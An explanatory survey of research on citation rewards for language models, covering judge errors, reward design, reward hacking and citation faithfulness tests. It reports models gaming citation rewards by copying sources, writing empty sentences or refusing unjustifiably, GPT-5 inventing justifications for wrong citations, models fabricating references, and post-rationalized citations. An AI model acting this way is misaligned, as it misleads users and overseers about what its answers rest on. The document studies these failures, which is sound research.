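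Verma examined the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 had accepted. In one, a court opinion attributes the words "statements must be analyzed in context" to an earlier decision. Verma changed the page number from the correct 364 to 371, a page that describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely wrote that the page explicitly made the point about context. It invented similar justifications for about two thirds of the errors it missed, so a model judge's stated reasons are not evidence that it found the support.

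A plain text search, like the one WebGPT's software ran on every quotation, would have caught many of these misses. GPT-5 wrongly accepted some citations where the opinion or brief quoted the earlier decision word for word, and in 92% of those the quotation was not on the cited page.

The strict instructions made all the judges catch more wrong pages but also reject more valid citations. Verma concludes that the judges became more suspicious in general and no better at telling good citations from bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on court opinions fit this conclusion, as the share of wrong pages it caught rose by 19 points and the share of valid citations it rejected rose by 25. Claude Opus 4.6 fits it less well, because those shares rose by 15 points and one point.

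These figures may slightly understate the judges' performance. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, and some wrong pages may support the claim by chance. Stronger models have also appeared since, but more capable models did not always do better in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than either Claude Sonnet model, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5.

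### Turning verdicts into rewards

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used ALCE's measures as a training reward. They started from LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta that rarely cited anything, and trained it to imitate cited answers written by GPT-3.5. They then rewarded it for three things:

- each key fact from the reference answer: +0.2 if the model's answer included it, −0.2 if not
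- each sentence: +0.2 if its citations supported it, −0.2 if not
- each citation: +0.2 if it was relevant, −0.2 if not.

WebGPT's reward model gave each answer a single score. Huang and colleagues instead placed each reward at the point in the text where the model earned it. The reward for a citation went at its closing bracket, the reward for a sentence at its last token, and the reward for key facts at the end of the answer. They also used a KL penalty like WebGPT's.

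Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first cites [1], which supports it, and [3], which is irrelevant. The second cites nothing, and the answer contains two of the three key facts. The model receives +0.2 at [1], −0.2 at [3], +0.2 at the end of the first sentence, −0.2 at the end of the second, and +0.2 at the end of the answer. A single overall reward would give the model only the total, +0.2, as if every part of the answer were mildly good. With separate rewards, training can discourage the irrelevant citation and the uncited sentence while encouraging the rest.

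The separate rewards beat a single reward on almost every measure. The team also tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates for each next sentence, the software keeps the highest-scoring drafts, and the best finished answer becomes a training example. This worked better than reinforcement learning, much as choosing the best of several answers had for WebGPT and GopherCite. Using both methods in succession worked best. Averaged over ALCE's measures of correctness and citation quality, the small model trained this way beat GPT-3.5 by 4.0% on ASQA and 10.6% on ELI5, but by only 0.9% on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists.

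TRUE supplied the citation rewards and scored the citations in the final test. Some of the gain may therefore come from exploiting TRUE's errors, as happened when Gao and colleagues used TRUE to select answers.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu using a language-model judge that, unlike TRUE, can give credit for partial support. The judge also checks whether uncited claims need a citation.

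Each snippet of text that DR Tulu's searches return has an identifier, and the model cites a snippet by putting its identifier in a tag around the claim. The citation-format score R is the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a real snippet:

R = matching identifiers / all cited identifiers

If the answer cites nothing, R is 0. The software then extracts the claims from the answer, and each claim gets a recall score r and a precision score p. For a claim with citations, r is 1 if the cited text supports it fully, 0.5 if it supports it partly, and 0 if it doesn't support it. p is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. For a claim without citations, r is 0 if the judge decides that it needs one and 1 if it doesn't, and p is always 1. The two scores combine into

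F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

which is 0 when r and p are both 0. The citation reward is

0.6 × (average F1 over all claims) + 0.4 × R

Suppose an answer makes four claims. Claim A cites two identifiers, one real and one invented, and the real snippet fully supports it. Claim B cites one real snippet that partly supports it. Claims C and D cite nothing, but only C needs a source.

| Claim | Recall r | Precision p | F1 |
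|---|---|---|---|
| A: full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C: no citation, needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: no citation, needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 1 | 0.67 |

Two of the three identifiers match real snippets, so R is also 0.67, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.67.

The precision score barely affects the result of this formula. The judge reads all the snippets behind a claim as one text, so adding a useless snippet to a good one doesn't lower the score, whereas ALCE would count the useless snippet as irrelevant. Text that supports a claim even in part can hardly be irrelevant to it, so in practice F1 is 1 for full support, 0.67 for partial support and 0 for none.

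If the model found a real snippet that fully supports claim C, its reward would rise to 0.85. Deleting either claim C or the invented identifier would raise it to 0.80. The citation reward alone therefore gives the model only a weak reason to look for a source when it could drop the claim. Other parts of DR Tulu's reward counteract this weakness. The largest is the rubric score, and many of the rubrics' criteria are specific facts that the answer should contain. Smaller rewards encourage the right format and up to three searches.

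### How GRPO uses the rewards

DR Tulu learns from these rewards through GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same question. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether a reward is good for the question at hand, since 0.67 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. In PPO, which WebGPT's developers and Huang and colleagues used, a second network called the value model estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group of attempts instead. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

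A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each failed attempt −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It also uses WebGPT's limit on each update and its KL penalty. Shao and colleagues exclude text returned by the search tools from these updates because the model didn't write it.

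If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Shao and colleagues therefore remove any revised rubric criterion on which all the attempts score the same. For each question, they keep at most five of the remaining criteria, choosing those that best separate the attempts.

The advantage applies to a whole attempt. If an answer scores below average despite one excellent citation, training makes that citation less likely along with everything else in the answer. Over thousands of questions, training should still make good citations more likely, because they raise the scores of the answers that contain them. But this signal is less precise than rewarding each citation individually.

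### The citation quality DR Tulu reached

Shao and colleagues measured citations on 100 questions about scientific literature from the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model from the judge used in training.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools, untrained | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% |
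| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, using Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised precision by 25 points and recall by 20, considerably more than imitation did. DR Tulu's lead over the OpenAI systems is less certain because those systems cite whole web pages. The evaluators had to download each page and use its text as evidence, whereas DR Tulu supplied the exact snippet. Ai2 ScholarQA, which follows a fixed sequence of retrieval and writing steps, had better citations than DR Tulu, so a well-designed procedure can produce citations at least as good as those from this kind of training.

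It isn't clear how much of DR Tulu's improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues continued training the model from step 650 of reinforcement learning to step 1,300, once with the citation reward and once without. The version without it scored 86.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, and the version with it scored 86.4. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a large decline in citation quality would probably have shown. The version without the citation reward also averaged slightly higher across four benchmarks, at 61.2 to 60.6. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics produced most of the gains.

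This comparison covers only the middle of training, after the citation reward had already influenced the model. In the main run, the team switched the reward off at step 650 because its score had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000. The model may plausibly have learned to cite early and kept doing so for a while without the reward, but not indefinitely. A run that never used the citation reward would test this better.

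The judge need not be stronger than the model it trains. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps using Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both as the judge and to write the rubrics. The resulting model scored 85.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with 85.8 when GPT models did both. Judging whether a snippet supports a claim seems easier than finding the snippet and writing the claim.

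### Rewarding the right paper

A reward based on support depends on a judge that can be wrong. *ATTRICITE* avoids this by giving a reward of 1 if the model picks the paper that the scientist cited and 0 otherwise. Software can check the match by comparing catalogue numbers, with titles as a fallback, so a fluent but mistaken justification can't change the result. With eight attempts per passage and rewards of only 0 or 1, GRPO works as in the example of two successes and six failures.

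Training used only 350 passages, all from papers published in 2024. On 299 passages from 2025, whose cited papers did not appear in the 2024 data, the model found the right paper 59.8% of the time, up from 49.4% before training (95% interval for the gain: 6.4 to 14.5 points). Searching for the first eight content words of each passage and taking the top result gave 35.5%. With the same tools but no such training, GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7% and the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0%. The training brought a model with 4 billion parameters close to some larger models, but the best large model was still well ahead.

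*ATTRICITE*'s reward avoids checker errors, but it accepts only the paper that the scientist cited. Several papers may support a passage equally well, and the model gets nothing for choosing one of the others. If the scientist cited the wrong paper, the model gets the full reward for repeating the mistake, because nobody checks whether the paper supports the passage. DR Tulu's reward, by contrast, can accept any snippet that satisfies the judge, including one that only looks right.

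## How models earn citation rewards without better grounding

A citation reward can reward the wrong behavior even if the checker judges every sentence correctly. Developers want informative answers that stay true to their sources, but the checker measures only whether a source supports each sentence. A model can raise that score by repeating its sources, saying less, or writing sentences too vague to be wrong. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a reward without achieving its intended goal.

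### Why copied sentences score well

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from a few retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker judged the passages to support. The prompt forbade citation markers, so the experiment measured support from the retrieved passages overall rather than from specific citations. But citation recall applies much the same test to the passages a sentence cites, so rewards based on it probably have the same weakness.

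The team counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered the ambiguous factual questions in ASQA, part of the ALCE test. The checker rejected 15.3% of the model's authored sentences but only 4.2% of its copied ones.

The checker could account for part of this gap, since entailment models tend to accept a statement that shares many words with its source. But human annotators found the same pattern in RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers. They marked errors in 12.2% of the sentences models wrote in their own words, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is a safer way to stay within the source, so a better checker would not remove the incentive to copy.

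Pham and colleagues express the incentive in one line. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the share of authored sentences it accepts, and ρ the proportion of the answer's sentences that are copied. The reward is then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With the ASQA figures, s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958. A model that copies a quarter of its sentences has an expected reward of about 0.875, and one that copies three quarters has an expected reward of about 0.930. Copying more therefore raises the reward by more than five points, while the sentences the model writes itself remain as unreliable as before.

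A model can also raise its citation score by writing less. An answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 2/3, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1 and improves the answer. But a model that can't predict which of its sentences will be unsupported can protect its score by leaving out every risky claim, including those the reader needed.

### What the reward did to one model

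To test whether a model would learn these shortcuts, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this reward alone, then repeated the run with two common defences, described below. The table shows the results on ASQA.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
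| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Exact match measures how many of the dataset's known short answers appear in the model's answer. A sentence is empty if the checker would accept it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The column shows what share of the authored sentences that pass the checker are empty.

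Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got worse. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%. ASQA's questions have several valid answers depending on how one reads them, and the fall in exact match shows that short replies, such as a 14-word quotation, left many of those out.

Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, learned a different shortcut. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it began reusing a set of empty sentences, most often "A film was made" and "A song was released". These earned a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of 0.5.

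An answer as vague as "A film was made" would score badly under the rewards described earlier, because Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 for every missing key fact and DR Tulu's rubrics reward specific content. Neither measure discourages copying, though, because a copied sentence that contains the right fact earns both the reward for the fact and the reward for support.

### Penalties that moved the problem

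The KL penalty, which WebGPT's training also used, kept the amount of copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative.

The KL penalty can't single out the shortcuts. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. Pham and colleagues set β to 0.04, so if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, training raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 12 (e^2.5), whether the extra 0.1 came from better grounding or from copying. A stronger penalty shrinks the increase in both cases.

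The copy penalty is a more direct fix. It subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. The team set its size to the measured gap between s_c and s_a, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined almost two thirds of the questions. A sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the checker must have accepted most of these refusals, because the reward could not otherwise have stayed at 92. According to a separate judge model, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty, across all four trained models, were unjustified because the passages answered the question at least in part.

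Copying doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. When the team ranked the answers in each pair by the same support score, copying by Qwen3.5-9B rose to 53.4%. Copying still rose to 44.9% when both answers in each pair had about the same amount of copying.

### Crediting only what the model writes

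Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the method that Pham and colleagues propose, changes which sentences can earn anything. A sentence gets zero if the model copied it, if the question alone would support it, or if the checker's probability p that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is

1 − ln p / ln 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.6 earns 0.26, and one with p = 0.9 earns 0.85. The model therefore earns more by writing sentences that the checker accepts with high confidence than by writing ones that barely pass.

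ASC also changes what training compares. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer it appears in, the imprecision noted earlier for DR Tulu. To measure how much this matters, the team applied GRPO's rule to answers from the untrained models. The rule hardly distinguished copied sentences from grounded ones, meaning authored sentences that are informative and supported. Among the sentences whose probability would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones more likely.

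Suppose a model gives two answers to a question. Answer A has two grounded sentences and one copied sentence. All three count as supported, so its reward is 1. Answer B has two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. GRPO gives every sentence in A an advantage of +1 and every sentence in B an advantage of −1, which encourages the copied sentence and discourages B's two grounded sentences. ASC pools all six sentences. If the checker is certain about the four grounded sentences, each gets +0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported sentence each get −1.41.

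The team tested ASC on four models and five datasets, three of which were not used in training. Across these 20 combinations, the median drop in the share of authored sentences without support was 38%, and the median rise in the number of supported authored sentences per answer was 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. The model also copied less and wrote slightly longer answers. Its exact match score on ASQA stayed about the same, at 44.9.

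Other methods also lowered the error rate, but 55 of 60 results came with more copying, more refusals, sentences with less content, or much shorter answers. Training with the KL penalty produced a higher average reward than ASC, 92.7 against 90.6, but two judge models preferred ASC's answers, so a developer choosing between the two by reward would have picked the worse method.

Each part of the method seems necessary. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the test for emptiness, the model's error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

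Human checks support the gain but suggest it is smaller than the automatic figures indicate. Annotators compared sentences by Llama-3.1-8B on 250 ELI5 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences unsupported and 24.8% of those written after ASC training. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with the 38% reduction measured with the judge model for the same model and dataset. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred the ASC-trained model's in 22 of 75 pairs, the original model's in 12, and neither in 41.

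ASC also made models decline to answer less often. In 85% of the original models' refusals, the judge found that the passages lacked the answer, so declining was justified. Models trained with ASC answered most of those questions anyway, and the judge usually preferred the refusal. The copy test only matches words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored, although ASC's models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. None of the four models had more than 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

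### When people reward the number of citations

Human raters can see that an answer like "A film was made" is empty, and most would mark it down. But they tend to be biased toward answers with more citations.

The best evidence comes from a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. It fitted a version of the preference formula used for WebGPT's reward model, with added terms that adjust the gap between the scores for differences between the two answers, such as their length or number of citations.

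The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer that leads an otherwise equal one by one unit on the study's normalized scale should win about 55% of votes. The advantage is small, but a model trained on many thousands of such votes could learn to exploit it.

To find out whether it mattered to users that citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the cited web pages. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Either value gives the answer with more citations about a 57% chance of winning. So users seem to have valued irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

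These are correlations, and models that searched more widely also cited more, so users may have liked the better research and not the citations themselves. Length was an even stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have more room for footnotes. A model labeled whether citations supported the claims, and models can be poor at this task, as Verma's test on legal citations showed. If the labels were often wrong, supporting and irrelevant citations would look more alike than they are.

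A reward model trained on votes like these would still learn to favor extra citations, largely regardless of what the cited pages contain. WebGPT's raters checked quotations under detailed instructions, so they were less likely than users of a public website to reward a citation that didn't support the answer.

### Evidence chosen to convince

Raters who check every quotation can still reward a misleading answer. Suppose one of ten trials of a food supplement found a benefit and the other nine found none. A chatbot writes that the supplement works and quotes the one positive trial. Because the source exists and the quotation supports the claim, a rater would give the answer full marks for citation recall and precision. Only someone who knew about the other nine trials could tell that the evidence was cherry-picked.

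Nakano and colleagues saw that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cite selectively, because leaving out contrary evidence did not affect its reward. GopherCite was even more vulnerable to this problem because it showed raters only one quotation.

Cherry-picking is harder to detect automatically than copying because software can't spot an omission without knowing what a fair answer would include. A rubric could list the main findings on both sides and deduct points for leaving one out, but whoever writes it would first have to survey the evidence. Judging answers by whether their sources support their claims was supposed to avoid that work.

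### Do such rewards teach models to invent sources?

If raters and reward models favour citations without checking them, a fabricated reference gets as much reward as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether this explains why chatbots fabricate references. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before any model answered a question.

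The study compared three families of open models at four stages of training, twelve versions in all. The first version in each family had only pretraining. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, the third then went through DPO, and the fourth was the finished release. None of them had retrieval, so they cited from memory.

Each version answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. Every question came with four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi used bibliographic databases and a language-model judge with web search to check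 whether the cited works existed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

Asking for citations had the clearest effect. It raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in versions trained beyond the base stage, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base versions. Asking for a longer answer raised the trained versions' share only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

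The base versions seldom cited anything, so their fall is less impressive than it looks. Only 5% of answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its trained version. When Naboulsi added three more models, one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, up from 47.8% to 71.7%. With all 15 models, the overall difference was 41.5 points, and the rise in the trained versions hardly changed.

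In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) report a similar pattern in academic-style documents generated with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. The study covered only 36 documents, or nine per system if they were evenly divided, which is too few to show much about any one product. But the results suggest that requiring citations may partly replace one kind of error with another.

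None of this shows that a reward taught the models to fabricate. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two sources when a user asks for two, and may invent them if it can't search for or recall real ones. Naboulsi acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from reward hacking. An answer with more citations also has more chances to include a fabricated one. In the 15-model analysis, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio between base and trained versions from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

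### The prediction that failed

The study also compared fabrication across training stages. For real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the finished ones. With all 15 models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these rarely cited works. The reasoning was that a model is especially likely to invent a convincing reference when a real one exists but the model is unlikely to recall it. But fabrication rose about as fast for well-known works, and the small difference could easily have been chance. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. With 15, it had an 83% chance, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

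The timing of the rise in fabrication also counts against the reward-hacking explanation, because most of the rise came during the imitation stage, which involves no reward. Compared with the base versions, the odds of fabrication were about ten times as high after imitation and 17 times as high after DPO, and the final stage didn't raise them further. The models may have learned from the examples that a good answer has citations, without learning to check that the works exist. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models trained on human preferences, but the experiment doesn't test that.

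Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model to test whether a carelessly designed reward would favour the models that fabricate more. The preference model used only surface features, namely the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, and had no information about whether the works existed. On a family of models that was not in its training data, it rated the finished version's answer higher than the base version's in 85.8% of pairs.

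The number of citations accounted for most of this preference. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, but 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. In the other 48, the preference model chose the finished version 38 times. These 48 pairs are too few to show that plausible-looking details don't matter. The result does show that a reward based on counting citations could favour a model that fabricates more, though not that any laboratory used such a reward.

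Exact rates such as 56.7% are uncertain. Only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand to test the automatic judgments, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. In a sample of 150, the automatic process caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. The databases also wrongly confirmed some citations, and correcting for this raised the difference from 33.5 to 47.8 points. Partway through the work, the share of citations the judge labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of questions had not changed. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to account for a rise from 5% to more than 50%.

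Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi observed models that others had already trained and did not change their rewards. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for the number of its citations and the other only for citations to works that exist. If the first copy fabricated many more citations than the second, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause.

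## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every check described so far and still be a post-rationalization, meaning that the model produced the claim from memory and then attached a source to it. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite's training does not rule this out.

How much it matters whether the model used the source it cites depends on what the reader wants. Suppose a chatbot says that the Harwick footbridge opened in 1934 and cites the council's page, which gives that year. A reader who only wants confirmation can find the date there, and the page is equally reliable whether or not the model relied on it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a page cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong, but such a page is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have passed over other pages that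 gave a different year.

A citation can mislead someone tracing an error if the model didn't use the cited page. Suppose the chatbot and the page both give the year as 1931, and the council corrects its page to 1934. If the model took the year from the page, its answer should now change. If the year came from training, the chatbot may keep giving 1931 with the same footnote, despite the correction.

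*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. A source can contribute to a statement without supporting it. If the model misreads a sentence about when work on the bridge began, no page backs its claim, but an auditor needs to find the sentence it misread.

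### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material to the model's input, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

They tested the second condition on Command-R+, which Cohere trained specifically to write answers grounded in documents. The model answered 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. The team then took a phrase that the model had cited a source for, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of a document that did not contain the claim, and ran the question again.

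When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command-R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. The team then added the name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it made no sense, and asked the question again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two documents.

When the phrase was added to a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the model cited that document for the phrase in 57% of cases (273 of 476). The figure was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 12% for documents retrieved for unrelated questions.

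The paper's summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, goes beyond what the test measured. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, which is not a direct measure of how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes the runs in which the original phrase did not reappear, about a third of the total. Including them lowers the figure to 39% (273 of 702). Command-R+ can also attach several documents to one phrase, so it could add the planted document without dropping a good citation, as it did in the Nixon example.

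Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the model could have got its answers from the planted documents alone. It repeated the phrase in 57 of the 273 cases when given only the planted document, and in 111 when given only the documents it had originally cited. Most planted documents therefore don't seem to have contained the claim. But 111 is surprisingly low, and they suggest that answers may be unstable when the input changes, which would make any test based on rerunning the model noisy.

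### A reproduction with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a stricter format. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the planted passage only by dropping the original citation.

Their software takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence in the answer and adds them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. It then reruns the question with the same prompt, finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one, and checks which passage that sentence cites.

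In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Another retrieved passage summarised the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

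A passage might also gain citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so the reproduction subtracts a control:

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original input exactly, and the software always picks the model's most probable next token, so the model would repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage. When the test swaps in a passage from a different question, the control has to be run separately. Without the planted words, the model cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

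The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. With nothing planted, the rate of citing that passage anywhere in the answer is 100%, because the test selected passages that the answer already cited. The 79–90% rate after planting is therefore not evidence of bad citing. If we count only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the effect is 10.6 to 19.7 points.

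In the main version, the model followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and their combined rate is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan describe it as roughly one citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID but not QAMPARI. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study's results don't show which of these differences explains its low rate.

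These rates are far below Command-R+'s 57%. The models differ, the reproduction allowed only one citation per sentence, and it kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, so none of these figures is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

### Search agents rewarded for right answers

Many systems now learn to search through reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward, which depends on whether the final answer matches a reference. This training might improve citations as a side effect, if a model that learns to rely on what it finds also learns to cite it. But a model that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

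Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search, but it didn't reward any of the three for their citations. The table shows how often each model's citation followed the planted words.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
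| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent showed a detectable improvement. R-Search was worse than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was three points worse (95% interval: 1.2 to 4.8 points). That difference was no longer significant when the team planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations more loosely.

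The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, a seven-point improvement would have halved the rate, so the study could easily have missed an agent's reduction from 14% to 10%. The results rule out a large benefit on that dataset, but not a modest one.

The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions. They had learned to search repeatedly in a format of their own, but Khan and Bhuyan disabled retrieval and gave every model the same five passages. This kept differences in searching from affecting the comparison, but it may also have changed the agents' behaviour. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. If the questions it skipped were the hardest to cite correctly, its rate looks better than it should.

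All four models have 7 billion parameters. The study has no version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of further training in general. It also didn't include a model like DR Tulu, whose reward covers citation support.

### What a moved citation shows

Both planting studies treat a citation that follows the planted words as a sign of post-rationalization. But such a citation doesn't establish how the model cites in general, because the test changes the second run.

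Suppose three models all answer "Heath Ledger" and cite the Ledger article. The first takes the name from the article, then chooses a passage to cite by looking for words shared with its sentence. The second recalls the name from training and chooses its citation the same way. The third also recalls the name, but chooses a passage by meaning. The planted words could make the first two models fail the test, although the first model's original citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, since the article supported the claim and caused it. The third model would pass, even though its original citation was unfaithful.

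The planting rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often citations are unfaithful. It measures how easily matching words can attract a citation. This susceptibility is still a serious weakness, because if shared wording can change a citation, the citation is a poor record of which passage the model used.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since their prompt tells the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the altered passage does contain the claim's words after the planting. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading fits. It seems generous in the Ledger example, because "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before naming a role and the intact article was still available. A longer or more complete fragment would make it more plausible. The planted words also always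 came at the end of a passage, so a tendency to give more weight to the end of a passage may have contributed.

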